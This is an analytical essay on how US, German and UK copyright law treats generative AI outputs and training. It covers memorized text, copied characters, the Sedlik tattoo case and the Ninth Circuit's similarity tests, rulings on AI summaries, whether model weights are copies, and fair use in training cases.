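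Getty Images sued Stability AI after Stable Diffusion produced pictures bearing versions of Getty's watermark. Even if copyright does not protect the watermark, its appearance is strong evidence that the model was trained on Getty's pictures, much as the fictitious listings in *Feist* were evidence of copying. It is far weaker evidence that a particular output came from a particular photograph, since Getty puts the same watermark on millions of them.

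Inpainting, in which a model fills in a hidden part of a picture, is the closest image equivalent to giving a language model half a passage and asking for the rest. A tester could cover an unusual object in a photograph and see whether the model restores it. If nothing in the visible part of the picture pointed to that object, restoring it would suggest that the model had memorized the photograph. Restoring the covered slats of a bench would not, because any competent model could guess them.

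### Testing for a copied character

Because of the Snoopy problem, a search for near-duplicates will often miss a copied character. Haviv and colleagues give the example of pictures of Super Mario that, to their knowledge, did not appear in any training set, but that a viewer would immediately recognize as Mario. They also cite He and colleagues (2024), who found that image models produced recognizable characters from indirect or generic prompts and kept the characters' defining features across poses, styles and scenes.

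The prompt is important evidence. If a user asks for a moustached plumber in blue overalls and a red cap with an M on it, much of the resemblance comes from the user, as it would if the user gave a language model a paragraph to repeat. Zhang and colleagues found that prompts containing the word "superhero", but not "Superman", could produce figures resembling Superman. The word "superhero" doesn't specify a red cape or an S on the chest, so those details must have come from training.

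Copying in fact can be easier to prove for a distinctive character than for an ordinary photograph, because two artists are very unlikely to invent the same one independently. Photographers can take similar pictures of the same bottle without copying each other. In a text, an invented name or an odd turn of phrase can provide the same kind of proof as a distinctive character.

### Using a model to measure what is common

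The tests so far treat common expression as a source of false positives. In *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal*, Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues (2024) propose measuring directly how common an expression is. Models tend to produce patterns that are frequent in their training data, so the paper suggests that an expression a model readily produces is probably generic and deserves less protection, while one it rarely produces is probably original.

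The idea addresses a weakness in filtering, which is that a judge who calls something a stock element often relies on general knowledge, a few examples from the defendant and perhaps an expert. A model has processed far more works than the judge, the defendant or the expert. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2024), in *Copyright Regenerated*, suggest that courts could use originality scores when deciding the scope of protection, and that the Copyright Office and companies negotiating licences could use them too. They present the scores as evidence for people to weigh and don't propose automating the decision.

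In one of several small experiments illustrating the idea, Hacohen and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 10,000 pictures, each containing either two or ten circles, then generated 1,000 new pictures. The model sometimes drew other numbers of circles but favoured two and ten. This confirms that frequency in the training data affects what a model produces, at least in a very simple setting.

They also hid parts of existing pictures and had Stable Diffusion fill them in. When they hid a dog on a bench, the model drew an empty bench. When they hid the apple in René Magritte's *The Son of Man*, which shows a man in a bowler hat with an apple in front of his face, it mostly drew men's faces. Adding the artist's name and the title to the prompt made little difference. By the proposed measure, the face is generic and the apple is original, which is sensible.

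The experiments with idioms are less encouraging. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completed "put words in someone's" with "mouth" at a probability of 0.74. But it completed "play it by" with "yourself" instead of "ear", at a probability of 0.37. A court relying on this score might have treated "play it by ear" as original, even though it is just as much a stock phrase. A stronger model would probably get the idiom right, but using one creates a bigger problem.

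More than 43% of *Harry Potter* lies in 50-token passages that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce at least half the time. Reproducing a passage of that length half the time requires an average probability of about 0.986 for each correct token, compared with 0.74 for "mouth". The comparison is rough because Llama received a longer prompt than GPT-2 did. Still, a simple version of the measure would rate J. K. Rowling's sentences as more generic than an idiom. Magritte's apple could be misjudged in the same way, since a model that had memorized the painting would put the apple back and make it seem generic.

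Famous characters raise the most serious objection. Mario appears in so many pictures that a model draws him easily, but copyright still protects him. Hacohen and colleagues recommend removing duplicates and pirated material from the data used for scoring. That would help with *Harry Potter*, since many of the copies are identical, but much less with Mario, since the pictures of him are not duplicates.

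Hacohen and Elkin-Koren partly anticipate this objection in a footnote, where they suggest that a very complex work could keep some protection even after becoming fully generic, but probably only against verbatim copying. For a character, that would be far less protection than *Towle* provides.

Several of the same researchers later took a narrower position in Haviv and colleagues' 2026 paper, which states that "popularity alone does not eliminate protection". They argue that expression loses protection when it becomes generic or functional, and that a character can be familiar to everyone without becoming either. This is a better account of the law, but it makes the original measure much less appealing, because frequency alone can no longer distinguish a generic expression from a famous one.

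A test for copying has to consider why an expression is frequent. Thousands of painters have put knights on hills without copying any one painter, whereas every picture of Mario derives from Nintendo's character. A useful score would therefore have to count independent sources instead of appearances. Cohen's approach would do this by removing everything derived from the claimant's work, which would leave many knights on hills but no Mario. But someone would first have to identify all the derived works, which may be as difficult as deciding the original dispute.

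A more practical test might be whether an expression was in use before the claimant's work. The decision in *Acuff-Rose* depended on a phrase's use before the song, although Hacohen and colleagues cite it as a case about a phrase that had become a cliché through overuse. A model trained only on works published before the claimant's could provide similar evidence of earlier use. If it readily produced the disputed phrase or image, the claimant could hardly have invented it. The model would need enough older training material to be reliable, and its failure to produce an expression would prove little, as "play it by ear" shows.

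### What the tests could show for the six samples

An exact match to sample A, the stock sentence, is almost no evidence of copying, because a model that was never trained on the claimant's novel could easily produce the same sentence. The claimant would need other evidence, such as an unusual name or a misprint from the novel repeated in the same output.

Sample B is about 400 tokens long, and a model that had not learned the text would have essentially no chance of producing it. A court would only need to rule out the prompt and any web page the system had retrieved as the source. If the model had learned the words from a pirated copy or a long quotation, that would not help the developer show independent creation.

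The plot summary in sample C shares no long run of words with the novel, so the passage calculation does not apply. A detailed sequence of invented events is still very unlikely to arise by chance. But the model may have learned the plot from reviews or an encyclopedia, which is harder to rule out. A tester could look for minor events that published summaries leave out. If the output included several of them, the novel itself would be the more likely source.

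Sample D, the generic knight, might receive a high similarity score just because both pictures show a knight at sunset. The claimant would need to show that the output was closer to the painting than other pictures of the same subject are. A few matching arbitrary details, such as the same broken branch in the same place, would be more persuasive than the overall score.

For sample E, the cartoon character, being able to recognize the character in the output is most of the proof of copying, as long as the user did not describe the character in detail. The claimant does not have to identify which drawing the model learned from.

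How strongly Sample F, the near-duplicate photograph, suggests copying depends on how much photographs of its subject can vary. Matching clouds or creases in clothing would be very hard to explain without copying. A plain product shot of a bottle on a white background is more ambiguous, because another photographer could have taken nearly the same picture. If repeated runs with different starting noise kept producing the same reflections on the bottle, coincidence would be much less plausible.

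## Comparing the output with the original

After filtering, a court must decide whether the output takes enough of what is left. American courts usually do this by imagining an ordinary person who looks at or reads both works. Courts disagree about how much that person should know about the filtering. The disagreement matters more for pictures than for texts, and in 2026 it led the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its test in a case about a tattoo.

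### The ordinary observer and the more discerning one

The Second Circuit's ordinary observer test draws heavily on Learned Hand's opinion in *Peter Pan Fabrics v. Martin Weiner* (1960), which concerned two dress fabrics with similar ornamental patterns. Hand thought ordinary buyers would overlook the differences unless they were searching for them, and would find the fabrics attractive in the same way, which he considered enough for infringement.

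The ordinary observer test works well if the claimant created nearly everything in the work. If much of the work consists of parts that anyone may copy, the observer may be reacting to those parts. In *Folio Impressions v. Byer California* (1991), the claimant's fabric had roses on a background from the public domain. The Second Circuit held that the observer of such a work has to be "more discerning" and disregard the background.

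It is hard to say how discerning this observer should be. *Knitwaves v. Lollytogs* (1995) concerned children's sweaters decorated with leaves and squirrels, and the defendant wanted the court to compare only the elements that copyright protected individually. The Second Circuit refused, because by that reasoning no painting could be original, since earlier painters have used all the colours. It compared the overall look of the sweaters and found infringement. The more discerning observer therefore has to ignore the unprotected parts while still judging the whole, which is difficult in practice.

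### The Ninth Circuit's two tests

In the Ninth Circuit, a claimant has to pass two tests. The extrinsic test is an objective comparison of the works after filtering out the elements copyright doesn't protect. Experts can testify about it, and a judge can reject a claim on this test without a trial. In the intrinsic test, only the jury decides, without expert help, whether an ordinary person would find the works substantially similar in their "total concept and feel".

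Judge Anthony Johnstone, concurring in the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), traced the phrase "total concept and feel" to *Roth Greeting Cards v. United Card* (1970). The trial judge in *Roth* had ruled against a card company because the elements its rival copied, such as common phrases, were mostly unprotected. The appeals court agreed that many of these elements were unprotected individually, but it held that the combination of words, drawings and layout was original and that the rival's cards had the same total concept and feel. Johnstone reads the phrase as an early name for the selection and arrangement of unprotected elements, which copyright does protect.

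The two-part test dates from *Krofft v. McDonald's* (1977), a dispute over whether characters in McDonald's advertisements copied a children's television show, *H.R. Pufnstuf*. Originally, the extrinsic test compared the works' ideas and the intrinsic test compared their expression. Over the next decade, judges moved more of the comparison into the extrinsic test. By *Shaw v. Lindheim* (1990), the extrinsic test covered every objective similarity in expression, and the court described what remained of the intrinsic test as "virtually devoid of analysis".

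The extrinsic test, which the judge applies, now also covers selection and arrangement, the legal idea behind "total concept and feel." Juries still receive the phrase without the idea that gave it meaning.

### How an overall impression restores what filtering removed

Suppose the claimant in sample D, the generic knight, brings the case to court. The comparison could go as follows:

1. The judge lists what the pictures share: a knight, a hill, a sunset, a low viewpoint and a dark figure against a bright sky.
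2. The judge removes all five, because painters have long used them.
3. The judge compares what is left, such as the armour, the clouds and the exact placing of the figure. Nearly all of it differs, but one bank of clouds is arguably similar.
4. The judge sends the case to a jury because of the clouds. The jurors look at the complete pictures and decide whether they have the same total concept and feel.

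The jurors see a knight on a hill at sunset in both pictures. They may well find the pictures similar, mostly because of the five elements that the judge excluded from the comparison. Telling them that copyright does not protect ideas may not help much, because they can still see those elements.

Filtered text is easier to show to a jury than a filtered image. In a case like *Harper & Row*, a lawyer could print the roughly 300 words that remained after filtering on a separate page and ask jurors to compare only those. A lawyer can't print a photograph without its camera angle, or a painting of a sunset without the idea of a sunset. Filtering a picture produces only a verbal list of which elements count, and jurors have to apply it from memory while looking at the whole image.

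This difference comes from the medium more than from the subject, but it is smaller for claims of non-literal copying. A plot does not appear on its own page either, and jurors who compare two novels about feuding families could be influenced by the feud. The Motion Picture Association's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026) points out that the Second Circuit also considers "total concept and feel" when it compares stories, along with theme, characters, plot, sequence, pace and setting. Even so, a judge can write down a sequence of events for the jury, which is harder to do with an image's composition.

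Jurors who rely on an overall impression can also make the opposite mistake and decide that two works feel different because of changes unrelated to the protected expression, such as a new material, a missing background or a different size. This probably happened in the Ninth Circuit's tattoo case.

### The photograph and the tattoo

In 1989 Jeffrey Sedlik photographed the jazz musician Miles Davis against a black background, with a finger to his pursed lips. Sedlik arranged Davis's fingers to suggest a series of musical notes, adjusted his hair, chose his clothes and jewellery, and directed the pose, expression and lighting. He registered the photograph in 1994 and made money by licensing it.

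In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, offered a free tattoo of Davis to a friend who played the trumpet. The friend sent Sedlik's photograph as the reference. Von Drachenberg traced it on a light box, made a stencil, transferred the outline to the friend's arm and did almost all of the shading freehand, with the photograph hanging beside her. Her shop described the tattoo on social media as "100% exactly the same as the reference".

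Copying in fact was therefore not in dispute. Von Drachenberg's defence on similarity relied on her changes. She had added shading and texture to the face and altered the waves in the hair to give a sense of movement. She had also left out the black background, Davis's clothing, part of the wrist and Sedlik's own reflection in Davis's eyes.

The trial judge refused to decide the case without a jury. In January 2024 the jurors examined the tattoo on the friend's arm and found that it was not substantially similar to the photograph. They found the same for the sketch and four social media posts. Von Drachenberg conceded that four other posts were similar because they included the photograph itself, but the jury found that those posts were fair use.

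A three-judge panel affirmed on 2 January 2026. It was reluctant to second-guess a jury's impression. Because a claimant must pass both tests, the panel did not need to consider the extrinsic one. Two of the judges, Johnstone and Kim McLane Wardlaw, wrote that they would have found infringement if the law had allowed it. Johnstone listed what the tattoo shared with the photograph: the finger pose, the expression, the hair around the face, the pattern of light and shadow, and the viewer's angle. Neither anatomy nor convention required that combination. Von Drachenberg's changes mattered little in this view, because an infringer cannot escape liability by pointing to what is new.

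The two judges' stronger objection was that courts can correct a jury's mistake only when it harms the defendant. If jurors find infringement because of unprotected similarities, judges can overturn the verdict under the extrinsic test, as they did for the singer Katy Perry in a dispute over the song "Dark Horse". The claimant has no equivalent remedy when jurors miss the copying of protected expression. According to Johnstone, the Ninth Circuit has never reversed a verdict of no infringement under the intrinsic test. Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026) describes the same imbalance.

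Wardlaw also pointed out that the Copyright Act expressly excludes concepts from protection, so a jury instruction about "total concept" contradicts the statute. She thought an ordinary observer was especially likely to miss copying between different media, and might almost never find that a photograph and a tattoo feel the same. This explanation of the verdict is convincing but unconfirmed, because the jurors gave no reasons.

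### What each side wants from the full court

On 9 June 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case en banc, before a larger group of its judges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win to Face Full 9th Circuit Review* (2026). The January opinions are therefore no longer binding, but the larger panel has to consider the criticisms in them. Bilyk (2026) reported in *Kat Von D can't erase copyright suit; Judges signal copyright rules changing?* that eleven judges would hear the case and that the court's short order gave no reasons.

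Sedlik wants the court to abolish the intrinsic test and keep what his petition calls a "one-step, objective test". His lawyer, William Patry, explained the proposal in *Major Change in Copyright Law?*, an episode of the podcast Law, disrupted. The judge would decide which parts of the plaintiff's work copyright protects and tell the jury. The jury would then decide whether the defendant's work contains a material amount of that protected expression. Patry also wants special verdicts, in which jurors answer separate questions, so that an appeals court can see what they decided.

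Von Drachenberg wants to keep her verdict. Her lawyer, Allen Grodsky, told the original panel that Ninth Circuit precedent bars judges from second-guessing how a jury applies the intrinsic test, as the Daily Journal reported in *9th Circuit weighs tattoo copyright dispute between Kat Von D and photographer*. A group of copyright scholars filed a brief supporting her in July 2026, according to *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026), a notice from IPPI, a policy institute at the University of Akron.

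The Motion Picture Association, whose members include Disney, Universal and Warner Bros., supported neither side. It asked the court to keep the intrinsic test but replace "total concept and feel" with "artistic effect" or "artistic impression". It argued that audiences experience a work as a whole, and that a tattoo only the jurors had seen in person was a poor reason to change the rules for films and novels. It also quoted Sedlik's petition, which accepts that people take in visual works through a "holistic" first view.

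The studios' wording would remove the conflict with the statute but not the more serious problems. Jurors would still judge a picture's artistic effect from the whole picture, including whatever the judge filtered out, and an appeals court would find that judgment just as hard to review. The point about audiences is sound, but it does not require a separate subjective test because the extrinsic test already covers the arrangement of the whole.

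At the argument on 29 September 2026, Sedlik's side again urged the judges to end the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

### What abolition would do to image claims

Removing one of two tests that a claimant has to pass should help claimants, but the benefit would be uneven.

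This change would help most with near-duplicates. If a model reproduced a stock photograph with slightly different colours, the photographer could ask a judge to rule on similarity without a trial. Winning such a ruling is almost impossible now. Johnstone found only one published Ninth Circuit opinion that had upheld one for a claimant under the intrinsic test, and the works in that case were in the same medium and "overwhelmingly identical". Many photographers cannot afford a trial over one picture, so the change could affect whether they sue at all. A photographer who lost before a jury would also have a real chance on appeal.

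Patry's proposal would not help claimants like Jacobus Rentmeester, who photographed Michael Jordan's leap, because he lost on the extrinsic test, which the proposal would keep. A claim over a generic knight might even become weaker, because the judge would tell jurors that the knight, the hill and the sunset do not count. At present, the defendant in such a case can hope to overturn a bad verdict on appeal, but the judge's instruction could save the cost of that appeal.

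The effect on characters is less obvious. In *Krofft*, the two sets of characters differed in the details of their costumes and features, and the jury's overall impression helped the claimants win. Character owners therefore have some reason to favor a test based on overall impression. Several of the studios that asked the court to keep it are suing Midjourney in California, where the Ninth Circuit's decision will apply. A claim over a close copy of a famous character should succeed under either version of the test, but a claim over a loosely drawn character, recognizable mainly by mood and genre, would be harder to win if a judge first had to name the character's protected traits.

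Abolishing the test would not make picture cases predictable. A judge who filters a photograph still has to describe its arrangement, and as Judge Kaplan showed in *Mannion*, the choice of description can decide the case. "Davis with a finger to the lips" is close to an idea, whereas a full account of the fingers, shadows and angle is close to the photograph. The law professor Eric Goldman says in Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace ‘Similarity’ Test* that nobody can draw the line between substantial and insubstantial similarity in a way everyone will like. The advantage of Sedlik's proposal is that the judge would have to write the description down, so that another court could disagree with it.

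### Summaries of news and of a novel

For text, the most useful comparison is between two rulings about the same product by Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan. He is handling a group of copyright suits against OpenAI that are still in the trial court.

In April 2025, Stein considered a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes *Mother Jones*, that ChatGPT produced unlawful abridgments of its articles. He found that the summaries were not substantially similar to the articles because they differed in style, tone, length and sentence structure. Copyright does not protect facts, so the summaries could repeat those in the articles.

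On 27 October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss a claim by a group of authors over ChatGPT's outputs. His main example was a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's fantasy novel *A Game of Thrones*. The summary differed from the novel in length and sentence structure, but Stein thought a more discerning observer could find the two substantially similar, because the summary conveyed the feel of the novel by repeating its plot, characters and themes.

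The rulings are much easier to reconcile if courts compare a summary with the original after filtering out the facts, rather than judging whether the two resemble each other as pieces of writing. Almost nothing remains of a news summary written in new words once the facts are removed, whereas a summary of *A Game of Thrones* still contains the invented events. The Second Circuit had already treated detailed retellings of fiction this way in *Twin Peaks Productions v. Publications International* (1993), which concerned a guidebook that recounted episodes of a television series at length.

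However, the October ruling should not have counted themes, which are ideas, and "feel" is as vague in a novel as in a photograph. A summary is also a tiny fraction of the book's length, and many reviews and encyclopedia entries retell the same plot. Stein only had to decide whether the claim was plausible, and he left fair use for later. A fuller analysis would identify which sequences of events the summary took and determine whether they were specific enough to count as protected expression under Hand's opinion in *Nichols*.

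*Advance Local Media v. Cohere* suggests that the difference between fact and fiction isn't all that matters. News and magazine publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, partly over summaries that its models wrote of their articles. Based on that difference alone, this claim should have failed, as the Center for Investigative Reporting's did. But in November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon, in the same Manhattan court, let it continue. She found that the publishers had plausibly alleged that the summaries went beyond the facts by repeating some of the articles' phrases and following their organization and style.

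| Ruling | Original | What the summary took | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Investigative Reporting, April 2025 | News articles | Facts, in a different form and style | Not enough |
| *A Game of Thrones*, October 2025 | Novel | Invented events and characters, in new wording | Plausible |
| Cohere, November 2025 | News articles | Facts, and allegedly some wording and organization | Plausible |

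An older case, *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), also supports the *Cohere* ruling. Comline sold English abstracts of Japanese business news. The abstracts shared no words with the Japanese articles, but the Second Circuit found that most of the disputed abstracts infringed because they followed the articles' order and structure so closely that they were almost translations.

The outputs were all text and the results still differed, so whether the original was fact or fiction explains them better than medium does, though not completely. A claimant can sue over the copying of invented events, but if the events are real, the claimant has to show that the summary followed the way the reporter told them. Similarly, a photographer of a real subject has to prove close copying of the composition, while the owner of a cartoon character does not.

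These are early rulings, and two of the three only allow a claim to continue. They are better evidence of what judges think matters than of how often such claims will succeed.

### Automating the comparison

Shunchang Liu and colleagues (2025) built CopyJudge, a system meant to automate filtering and comparison for pictures. It uses vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Following the three steps of the *Altai* test, it breaks each picture into elements such as subject, composition and colour, removes the commonplace ones, and compares the rest. Several models score the similarity independently, then revise their scores based on each other's reasons. A final model combines the results into a judgment with a written explanation.

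The researchers reported that CopyJudge identified infringing pictures about as well as the best existing methods and worked on more kinds of copying, including copied characters as well as near-duplicates. They also used its judgments to rewrite prompts so that an image generator would avoid the protected elements and keep the rest of the scene.

The written reasons are the most useful part because they list what the system removed, so a lawyer can object to a particular item. A similarity score alone does not allow this, and the jury in *Sedlik* gave no such list.

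The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. No large collection of court verdicts on generated pictures exists, so the labels in such tests reflect people's opinions about replication or a researcher's choice of famous characters. A system can match those labels and still get the law wrong. The filtering also depends on what the models classify as common, and they do not search for earlier works as a defendant in *Acuff-Rose* would. They may classify a picture of Mario as infringing because the character is famous, or an obscure artist's invention as generic because it was not in their training data.

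Debate between models helps with careless mistakes, but models that learned from similar pictures will probably misjudge the same elements, and debate won't correct that. In any system of this kind, a comparing model that sees the whole pictures can, like jurors, still be influenced by the filtered elements. If it sees only written descriptions of what is left, it loses the small visual details on which thin protection depends. CopyJudge would be reasonable for screening many outputs before a person looks at the doubtful ones, but its judgment would be weak evidence in court.

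### Verdicts on the six samples

The verdicts below assume that the claimant has proved copying in fact, and they leave out fair use. They apply American law as of early December 2026.

Two of the three pairs have the same result for text and pictures. Claims over the stock sentence and the generic knight fail, and claims over the 300 words and the near-duplicate photograph succeed. The third pair, the plot summary and the cartoon character, differs in how certain the result is. Both reuse an author's inventions in a new form, but a summary compresses them until some are too general for copyright to protect, while a drawing of a character usually shows nearly all of its protected appearance. A full-length sequel that used a novel's well-developed characters would be a closer match for the cartoon, and its writer would face more legal risk than the writer of a summary.

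| Sample | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. Stock sentence | Almost certainly does not infringe | The match is exact, but filtering leaves little or nothing to compare. |
| B. 300 words of a novel | Almost certainly infringes | The sequence of words is protected, and the output repeats all of it. |
| C. Detailed plot summary | Uncertain; probably infringes if it follows the novel scene by scene | Invented events count even in new wording, but a short outline contains only ideas. A similar summary of a history would probably not infringe. |
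| D. Generic knight | Probably does not infringe | The pictures share only common elements. The main risk is a jury that reacts to the overall impression. |
| E. Cartoon character in a new pose | Very likely infringes | The recognizable combination of traits is protected, and a new pose does not remove it. |
| F. Near-duplicate photograph | Very likely infringes | Even thin protection covers a near-identical copy, although the intrinsic test gives a Ninth Circuit jury room to disagree. |

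## Claiming over the training copies and the model itself

An author who loses over an output can still sue over the copies the developer made to train the model. This applies to the novelist in sample A, whose work shares only a stock sentence with the output, and to the painter in sample D, whose work shares only a generic knight. If the developer copied the whole novel and the whole painting into its training files, it copied all their protected expression, whatever the model later produced.

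Most of the difference between text and images disappears when the claim is over training copies, because a training file contains the whole work and filtering out the unprotected elements matters little. A photographer of vodka bottles, with only thin protection, is in nearly as good a position as a novelist. Copying in fact is also easier to prove, because the developer's own records may show which files it used.

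Developers mostly answer claims over the training copies by arguing fair use. A separate dispute is whether the finished model is itself a copy. This matters because a developer can delete its training files but can't run the product without the model's weights, and because a developer can train a model in one country and distribute it in another.

### Whether the weights are a copy

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London issued apparently conflicting rulings within a week of each other. The Munich case concerned song lyrics and the London case concerned photographs, so at first the rulings look like good evidence that the medium matters.

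GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" (Bird & Bird, *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*). GEMA argued that ChatGPT returned large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025).

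The court had to decide whether memorization in the weights counts as reproduction under German law, which follows an EU directive covering reproduction "by any means and in any form". According to the law firm CMS, the court considered it irrelevant that OpenAI's models held the lyrics only as probability values spread across many parameters. It was enough that the models could produce recognizable lyrics. The court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in this sense, and it ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing them or storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists an appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

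OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining, which permits automated analysis of works to find patterns. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court applied the exception to copies made while building the dataset but not to training the model itself. Wyczik objects in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the ruling stretches the meaning of reproduction and undermines the exception, because the memorization was incidental. This is a reasonable policy argument but a weaker legal one, because EU law exempts incidental copies only if they are temporary, and the weights last as long as the model does.

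Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its claim over training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, as Tobitt (2025) reported for Press Gazette. Its main remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies that someone else may have made. Under section 27(3) of the UK's copyright statute, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

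Getty argued that the weights met this definition because producing them involved copying its photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" could be intangible, but held that an infringing copy must still be a copy. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* quotes her reasoning that it isn't enough that copying happened while the model was being made. Someone who photocopies a textbook and then writes notes from it has made an infringing photocopy, but using the photocopy doesn't make the notes a copy.

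In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge's technical finding was that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's works, according to Adde (2026). The conflict with the Munich ruling is less direct than it sounds, because Getty had not argued that the model was or contained a copy of any of its works, as Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of Gen AI* points out. Getty argued that section 27(3) doesn't require the model to be or contain a copy. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on that question.

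Even a win for Getty might have limited practical effect. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that people in the UK import the weights only when they download the model. The web version runs on servers abroad, so it would presumably not infringe under this theory.

In August 2024, an American court had ruled the other way on images in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in which a group of artists alleged that Stable Diffusion contained compressed copies of their work. They quoted Stability's chief executive boasting that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. The model's weights are far too small to do that, but a judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim must assume that the factual allegations are true, and Judge William Orrick let the claim continue. He did not think it mattered at that stage that the model might store the works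 as mathematical representations.

| Case | Works | Legal question | Basis for the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GEMA* | Nine song lyrics | Is memorization in the weights a reproduction? | The models could produce the lyrics recognizably | Yes |
| *Getty* | Photographs | Must an imported "infringing copy" be a copy? | Getty did not argue that the weights stored its pictures | Yes, so the weights did not infringe |
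| *Andersen* | Illustrations and other art | Could the weights legally be a copy? | The judge assumed the artists' allegations were true | The claim continues |

The medium does not explain these results well. *Getty* and *Andersen* both concern pictures and versions of Stable Diffusion, yet only Getty lost. The Munich court's reasoning in *GEMA* would apply as readily to the memorized portrait of Ann Graham Lotz as to a lyric. An English claimant suing over lyrics would still have to show that someone had imported the weights, which would be difficult for a chatbot running on foreign servers.

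The evidence explains more of the difference between the two rulings than the medium does. GEMA chose nine famous lyrics that appear many times on lyrics websites, and it could compare each one with the output. Getty's claim covered a huge library, and most of those pictures probably left no recoverable copy. The statutes explain much of the rest, because the German court applied the reproduction right directly, while the English court interpreted a rule about imports. The medium may still have helped GEMA indirectly, since a word-for-word match is simpler to prove than a near-identical picture.

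The English finding also leaves open a different claim, which Getty did not ask the court to decide. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, says the model's pictures may be nearly identical to training images even though the model does not store those images. If a short prompt reliably produced a particular photograph, a claimant could argue that the weights must contain it in some form.

### What the copying is for

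Whether copying counts as fair use under American law depends heavily on its purpose. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart that training a language model on books was highly transformative, meaning it served a new purpose rather than replacing the books.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models but did not allege that Claude's outputs copied their books. Judge William Alsup compared training to a person reading to learn to write, and held that the training was fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, against thirteen authors. Even prompts designed to extract their books produced no more than about 50 words and punctuation marks from any one book.

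The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September in the OpenAI cases before Judge Stein, makes the strongest version of this argument. It appears to be the government's first direct intervention in a training case, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The Department mainly argues that courts must judge each use of a work separately. OpenAI copied articles during training so that a model could learn statistical patterns, and this copying gave the public nothing to read. If ChatGPT later reproduces an article, that is a different use, which a court can assess separately.

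The third fair use factor, the amount taken, would seem to count against training because developers copy entire works, but the Department argues that the factor depends on how much of the work the public can get from the use. The Second Circuit reasoned this way when it approved Google Books, which scanned whole books but showed users only short extracts. The argument applies equally well to a whole photograph.

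Courts have long allowed technical copying that does not pass an author's expression on to a new audience, as in plagiarism detection and the reverse engineering of software. Matthew Sag, who named the Snoopy problem, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that training a language model is a larger-scale example of such copying. The brief formally supports neither side, but its conclusions would help OpenAI.

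But Sag thinks the Department separates training from output too sharply. Suppose a developer trained a model only on the *Harry Potter* novels, and it reliably produced stories with Rowling's characters and plots. It would be artificial to ignore those stories when deciding what the training was for. This seems right, and it makes evidence of memorization relevant even to a claim over training copies. It also means that a few passages extracted under unusual conditions should not count for much.

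The news publishers suing OpenAI argue that the company had no good reason to copy their articles in particular. PayAuthors reports their claim that OpenAI's and Microsoft's own experts admit the models did not need news content to generalize. The publishers also deny that putting an article online gives implied permission, because they objected through terms of use and by blocking web crawlers. The argument about need is effective against a defendant who says that training would be impossible without news. But a model could probably do without any single source of text, so every owner could make the same argument until nothing was left to train on.

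The Third Circuit's decision in *Ross*, four weeks after the Department's statement, is more useful to the publishers. Ross lost on fair use even though its users saw only judges' words and never a Westlaw headnote. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's description of the use as "minimally transformative at best". The court treated training as an intermediate step towards a product that did the same job as Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, charged similar prices and won over some of Westlaw's law firm customers.

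The Third Circuit considered the training and the competing product together, though a strict application of the Department's approach might have separated them. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning also threatens generative AI companies. Before the appeal was argued, Jahner (2026) described substantial differences in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*. Ross's system was not generative, and it competed more directly with the owner of the material. A chatbot that can translate a letter or debug a program has many purposes that a newspaper does not, but a product trained on news articles to answer questions about the news is closer to Ross's.

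An image generator's purpose may be even closer to that of the works it was trained on. The Department's examples of new purposes, such as editing an email or translating a passage, all involve language, and its statement is about training on written works. An image model trained on photographs and illustrations mostly makes pictures, and people use those pictures on book covers, in advertisements and beside articles, as they used the originals. The Department describes this competition when it mentions, as a benefit of AI, that a small publisher can generate an illustration that might otherwise require a photographer or a licence.

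This is probably the artists' best argument, though it doesn't settle the issue. Art students also study pictures to make pictures, so Alsup's comparison with a reader works about as well for them. The difference comes from how people use the product. A developer whose model handles both words and pictures could point to a much wider range of purposes than the maker of a dedicated image generator.

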